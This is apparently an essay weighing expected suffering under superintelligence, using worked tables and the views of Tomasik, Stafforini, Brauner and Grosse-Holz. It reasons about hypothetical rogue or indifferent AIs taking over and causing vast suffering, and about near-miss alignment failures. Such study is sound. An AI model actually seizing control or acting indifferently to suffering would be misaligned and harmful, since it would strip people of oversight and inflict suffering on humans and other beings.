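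The claim about total suffering is harder to defend, because a takeover may be only a short part of an AI's existence. Ten years of suffering for all eight billion people would total 80 billion years. The trillion miserable supervisors in the earlier factory example would suffer that much in 29 days. A weak AI that survived would probably become a strong one and could build the same factories, so its takeover would add only a tiny amount to the total.

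The comments on the post come close to this objection. One reader points out that an AI might want people to suffer. Someone replies that the AI's strength at the time of takeover would then hardly matter, since a weak AI would grow strong and the transition would be negligible compared with what followed. The same reasoning applies to an AI that causes suffering through indifference. The post also concedes in a footnote that the engineered substitutes for people might suffer. Suffering would be more likely the more closely they resembled people.

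The post concludes that delaying an alignment failure until AI is more capable would reduce suffering even if the failure could not be prevented. But this comparison covers only AIs that win, and a weaker AI is more likely to lose. A weaker AI could also alert people to the danger in time to prevent later failures. The post treats this second objection as serious but does not try to resolve it.

Including the chance of defeat can reverse the conclusion. If a weak AI had a 20% chance of winning and its victory would cause 100 units of suffering, the expected suffering would be 20 units, ignoring harm from failed attempts. A strong AI with a 90% chance of winning would cause an expected 27 units if its victory caused 30, but only 9 if its victory caused 10. Delay would therefore help only if the stronger AI's victory caused so much less suffering that this outweighed its higher chance of winning.

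## Whether expected suffering would rise or fall

A superintelligence might end most suffering, cause some through indifference, or fill whole planets with it by mistake. Expected suffering is the sum of the suffering in each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability. Nobody has data for these numbers, but an invented example shows which of them matter most.

### A worked example

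Let today's suffering be 1, and suppose there are only three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Suffering | Probability × suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI has good values | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| The AI is indifferent to suffering | 0.35 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Near miss | 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Total | 1 | | 53.56 |

The most likely outcome is that suffering falls by 90%. But expected suffering is about 54 times today's level, and 93% of it comes from near misses, which have only a 5% chance of happening. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every number in the table, yet one could say that suffering will probably fall and the other that expected suffering will rise.

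If the chance of a near miss is lowered to 0.00005 (one in 20,000) and the difference is added to the chance of good values, total expected suffering drops to about 3.6, nearly all of it from indifference. If an indifferent AI's machines also can't suffer, the total is about 0.1, far below today's level.

The first change is about how often alignment goes slightly wrong, and the second is about whether machines can feel. The second makes little difference without the first. If machines such as factory robots can't feel, but the chance of a near miss is one in twenty, the total is still about 50, as long as the victims of the near miss can suffer. Those victims might be animals or copies of human brains.

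With unfeeling machines, expected suffering stays below today's level if the chance of a near miss is less than about one in a thousand. But that threshold depends on a near miss causing 1,000 units of suffering. If it caused a million, a chance of one in 20,000 would again add 50 units to expected suffering. Nobody knows the probability or the severity of a near miss to within a factor of a thousand.

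The example also affects what people who mainly want to prevent suffering should work on. With the original numbers, removing the last 0.1 units of suffering from the good outcome would lower the total by 0.06, while making a near miss one percentage point less likely would lower it by about 10. In the most optimistic version, removing all suffering from the good outcome would lower the total slightly more than eliminating the chance of a near miss.

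### What would happen without superintelligence

The baseline could be today's suffering or the suffering in a future without superintelligence. In that future, people might stay on Earth and live much as they do now, or settle other planets and take farms and wildlife with them. If settling other planets led to 20 units of suffering, a superintelligence with an expected total of 3.6 would be a great improvement, but one with an expected total of 54 would be worse.

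The baseline for expected suffering may not be zero, even if all life on Earth would otherwise die out. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that extraterrestrials, a new intelligent species on Earth, or an AI that humans had lost control of could settle the planets that humans would have reached. They expect human values to be closer to what we would want after careful reflection than these settlers' values would be.

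Suppose settlement by humans would cause 10 units of suffering and settlement by anyone else would cause 20. If others have a 30% chance of arriving when humans don't, the expected suffering without humans is 6 units. Human extinction would then prevent 4 units of expected suffering, not 10. If that chance were above 50%, expected suffering would be lower with humans than without them.

### Tomasik's comparison of two futures

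Tomasik compares his made-up figures for a rogue AI with similar ones for a "human-inspired" AI, which reflects human values:

| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and internal components | 20 | 30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | 80 | 60 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | – | 100 |
| Wild animals, real and simulated | – | 3.2 |
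| Sadists with computing power | – | 15 |
| Extreme or bizarre projects | 10 | – |
| Making the universe larger or longer-lasting | 100 | 70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | −50 |
| Total | 210 | 228.2 |

Tomasik expects human empathy to make experiments less painful, just as people now try to limit pain in animal research. But pursuing human values might require more workers that can feel, because a simulated happy life needs constant computation, while a paperclip needs little attention once it exists.

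The largest difference comes from simulations that people would want for their own sake. Players might kill conscious monsters in a game, or spiders might eat insects on the ceiling at a simulated party. Tomasik doesn't think most such simulations would contain intense suffering, but there could be so many that it would matter even if only a small share did.

The human-inspired future comes out about 9% worse, but halving the figure for valued simulations would reverse this by lowering its total to 178, well below the rogue AI's. Leaving out the most speculative rows, on enlarging the universe and on unforeseen ways to reduce suffering, would instead widen the gap, giving 208 units for the human-inspired future and 110 for the rogue AI. The comparison is therefore useful as a list of things to consider but gives almost no evidence about which future is worse.

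Tomasik's estimate also assumes that the rogue AI wants more of something. An AI whose goal was to eliminate something, such as cancer, might want to make the universe smaller. For such an AI, he suggests subtracting 50 units instead of adding 100 for enlarging the universe, which would reduce the rogue AI's total to 60. He guesses that these AIs are less common than those that want more of something. Neither column includes near misses, which dominated the worked example and which he discusses separately.

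### Two forecasters with different answers

In *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, Tomasik gives a 72% chance that human-inspired settlement of space would cause more suffering than it prevents, and a 52% chance that human-controlled AI would lead to less expected suffering than uncontrolled AI. An earlier list gave 65% for a slightly different version of the second claim. He describes most of these probabilities as quick, intuitive guesses.

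Tomasik's friend Pablo Stafforini answered the earlier list without first looking at Tomasik's numbers. In *My beliefs* (2015), he gave only a 5% chance that human control would lead to less suffering, because he thought an uncontrolled AI would probably cause none. He expected a human-controlled AI to cause some suffering but much more happiness.

Tomasik and Stafforini disagree here mainly about what can suffer. Stafforini thinks Tomasik counts too many of a rogue AI's machines as sentient because Tomasik believes that what suffers depends partly on what we decide to care about. If Stafforini is right, most of the 3.5 units from indifference in the worked example would disappear.

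Vinding gives a reason to doubt that suffering is present in all matter or computation. Some people never feel pain or suffering, yet their brains are full of particles, living cells and information processing, so none of these can be enough by itself to produce suffering. This suggests that an AI could compute a great deal without causing any suffering, but it doesn't show that a complex robot in danger would feel nothing.

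The two friends were answering different questions about space settlement. One question on the earlier list was whether settlement would cause "net suffering", by which Tomasik meant more suffering than it prevented. Stafforini took it to mean more suffering than happiness and gave that a 1% chance. But he also gave a 99% chance that there would be more suffering after settlement than before it. He was therefore much more optimistic than Tomasik about the future as a whole, but even more confident that suffering would increase.

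Stafforini, in *My beliefs, updated* (2020), calls his old numbers outdated. He raised the 1% to 10% but left the 5% unchanged. These figures are two people's judgements, and such judgements can change tenfold in a few years.

### The argument from what agents want

Brauner and Grosse-Holz first ask what would happen if people spread today's world to other planets. In their model, total welfare is positive if each animal's welfare counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number, which gives small animals relatively more weight.

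This happens because the square root gives small animals much more weight. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a person counts for a millionth of a person if weighted by neuron count, and a thousandth if weighted by the square root. Tomasik's rule gives small animals even more weight, so that suffering in about 240 fruit flies is as bad as comparable suffering in one human. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that extrapolating from today leaves the answer unclear.

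They argue more generally that future agents will use powerful tools to get what they want. If these agents think carefully about morality, they will probably come to value some of the things we would value after careful thought. If their values instead drift at random, they will probably end up valuing things we consider neutral, because there are so many possible goals that drifting to the exact opposite of ours would be a remarkable coincidence.

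This is a good reason to expect agents to deliberately create happiness more often than suffering. It is less reassuring when something singles out the opposite of our values, such as a programming error that reverses an AI's goal or a threat to harm whatever a rival cares about most. Neither requires a coincidence, so the vast number of possible goals does not make either unlikely.

Carl Shulman uses the same difference in what agents want to argue that a little benevolence could make the future good overall. In his example, people devote a hundred times as many resources to creating happiness as to creating suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that a mind designed to be happy would probably contain far more happiness than a worker using similar resources would contain suffering, because the worker would be designed to do its job.

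If 1% of resources went to happy minds and 99% to workers that suffered, suffering would outweigh happiness unless the happy minds produced at least 99 times as much feeling per unit of resources as the workers did. If they produced 1,000 times as much, there would be about ten times as much happiness as suffering. Nobody knows the real ratio. It might also be easier to make a mind suffer than to give it a good life, if a good life requires freedom, company and variety while one unrelenting pain is enough to ruin it.

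Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue that if designers of digital workers cared even slightly about them, they would probably prefer workers whose lives contained more happiness than suffering. Evolution may have made animals' pains more intense than their pleasures, but designers wouldn't have to copy that.

They conclude that space settlement would have negative expected value only on views that give suffering relatively strong priority. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* disputes their optimism about human survival and suggests that extinction may be the lesser evil, given how bad the future could be. Its authors committed to that side before studying the question, so it is more useful as a collection of objections than as evidence of what a neutral investigation would find.

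### Whether later generations could decide

People today don't have to resolve this question if their descendants can decide later whether to colonise space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz discuss this as a possible reason to keep humanity alive. Later generations may know more about consciousness, think more clearly and have better values. If they found that colonising space would be terrible, they could choose not to do it.

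Forgoing space settlement would require everyone to stay at home, since one group that left could settle other planets on its own. Everyone would also have to give up whatever they hoped to gain from settlement. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think people good enough to make this sacrifice would probably settle space fairly humanely anyway. The option is least useful against an indifferent AI or a cruel ruler, where it is most needed, because neither would stop for moral reasons.

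In one rough calculation, being able to decide later added only 0.07 to the expected value of the future. The calculation assumed that this value was 90% likely to lie between −0.9 and 0.9 on an arbitrary scale.

### Total suffering and the balance with happiness

Some of these arguments are about how much suffering there will be, and others are about whether happiness will outweigh it:

| If this is true | Total suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
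|---|---|---|
| Few agents want suffering for its own sake | Lower | Higher |
| Agents care slightly about their workers | Lower | Higher |
| Agents create extra minds that are always happy | Unchanged | Higher |
| Settlers spread to more planets | Higher, unless nobody there suffers | Depends on what life there is like |
| Work or war causes suffering as a side effect | Higher | Lower |
| A few futures contain extreme suffering | Higher | Lower |

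Shulman's argument is mostly about the balance between happiness and suffering, because adding happy minds does not help those who suffer. Showing that total suffering will fall requires a different argument, such as that agents will care enough to protect their workers.

Stafforini accepted this consequence in 2015. He thought effective altruism made a large future more likely by reducing the risk of extinction, so he expected it to cause more suffering but even more happiness. Brauner and Grosse-Holz likewise acknowledge that settling space would multiply the total amount of suffering, and that people who see little value in creating happy beings would gain little from it.

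### Whether the numbers are too uncertain to use

Brauner and Grosse-Holz observe that people in the past who tried to judge the value of the future would probably have got it wrong. Some would not have known there were other planets to settle, and others would not have considered that animals mattered. We may be missing something equally important. Tomasik says his comparison has "huge error bars" and that something he has not thought of could outweigh everything in it.

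Someone who cannot choose between the three versions of the worked example knows only that expected suffering is between 0.1 and 54. Today's level is 1, so they cannot tell whether expected suffering would rise or fall.

One response is to average the versions, weighting each by how plausible it seems. But a person who is 90% confident in the most optimistic version and 10% confident in the most pessimistic one gets an expected level of suffering of about 5.5, well above today's level. With this method, a version that the person thinks is unlikely can determine the answer if the harm in it is large enough.

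Some people think we should give worse outcomes more weight than their probability alone would, so that small chances of disaster count for more. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* argues for such a risk-sensitive rule and finds that rules of this kind sometimes favour bringing human extinction closer.

A simple rule of this kind starts from the worst outcome, then subtracts each possible improvement multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. In the version of the example with a one in 20,000 chance of a near miss, the chance of avoiding one is 0.99995 and the chance of good values is 0.64995. The risk-weighted total is:

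1,000 − 0.99995² × (1,000 − 10) − 0.64995² × (10 − 0.1) ≈ 5.9

Without the squares, the same calculation gives the ordinary total of 3.6. The weighting makes the future look worse without changing the facts, so people have to decide how cautious to be as well as what they believe.

*High risk, low reward* offers a reason to think the future is smaller than the astronomical estimates suggest. If humanity has the same chance r of dying out in every century, the expected number of further centuries is:

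(1 − r) / r

An extinction risk of 20% per century gives an expected future of only 4 centuries, while a risk of 0.1% gives 999. The paper is about the value of preventing extinction, but if every century contained the same amount of suffering, expected total suffering would shrink in proportion to the expected number of centuries. Expecting a very long future despite a high risk today requires believing that the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. According to the paper, this belief is poorly supported.

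The formula is less reassuring when the danger comes from AI, since a superintelligence that killed every human could go on causing suffering afterwards.

### What the limits of technology might reveal

Some features of the far future may be easier to predict than others. In *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, Vinding considers futures in which technology has reached its physical limits in areas such as computing and materials. He thinks these futures are plausible, meaning perhaps more than 10% likely. If computing power kept growing at its current rate, it could reach its limit within about 250 years.

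Agents with very different goals all have reasons to want better technology. Vinding therefore expects advanced civilisations to end up with similar machines, just as similar eyes evolved separately in different groups of animals. The civilisations could still differ greatly in their goals, their institutions, the programs they run and the amount of space they control.

If he is right, inventing a faster chip may have little long-term effect because someone else would have invented it eventually. Efforts to improve values and institutions could matter more, since competition seems to push them less strongly in any one direction. This fits the worked example, where good values and indifference lead to very different amounts of suffering with the same technology.

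Vinding also suggests that a civilisation with nothing left to invent would still badly want information about others like it, because they would be the main threat to its power. This would give it a reason to run simulations that might contain suffering minds.

He presents these ideas as conjectures, and they don't establish how likely suffering is to rise. He leaves open whether a future with many advanced civilisations would contain more suffering than one with few. We might learn from the limits of technology what such civilisations could do, but not whether they would be kind.

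### Measures that help under most assumptions

People can sometimes choose between two actions without knowing the total. If one of them lowers expected suffering in every version of the example, they don't have to decide which version is right.

For instance, developers might find a safeguard that reduces the suffering in a near miss from 1,000 units to 100 and has no other effects. The total would fall from 53.6 to 8.6 in the most pessimistic version, from 3.62 to 3.57 in the middle one, and from 0.115 to 0.07 in the most optimistic one. The benefit varies about a thousandfold, but the safeguard lowers the total in all three versions.

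Tomasik recommends looking for AI designs that would cause less suffering if control failed. He would much rather lose control of an AI whose goal was to minimise something than one whose goal was to maximise something. Better cooperation between countries might also reduce suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect it to reduce the risk of extinction and help people develop powerful technologies safely. It could also make AI systems less likely to fight or threaten one another.

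Real safeguards have drawbacks, which can make it uncertain again whether they reduce expected suffering. Suppose the safeguard takes a year to build, and the delay lets a careless rival finish first more often. This raises the chance of an indifferent AI from 35% to 40% and lowers the chance of good values by the same amount. The safeguard still helps in the most pessimistic and most optimistic versions, where the totals fall to about 9.1 and 0.07. But in the middle version the total rises from 3.6 to 4.1, because near misses were already rare and indifference is now more likely.

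A safeguard is much easier to justify if it takes little time, or if rival developers agree to use it too. It also needs testing for side effects, since a measure that keeps an AI obedient would help a cruel ruler as much as a kind one.
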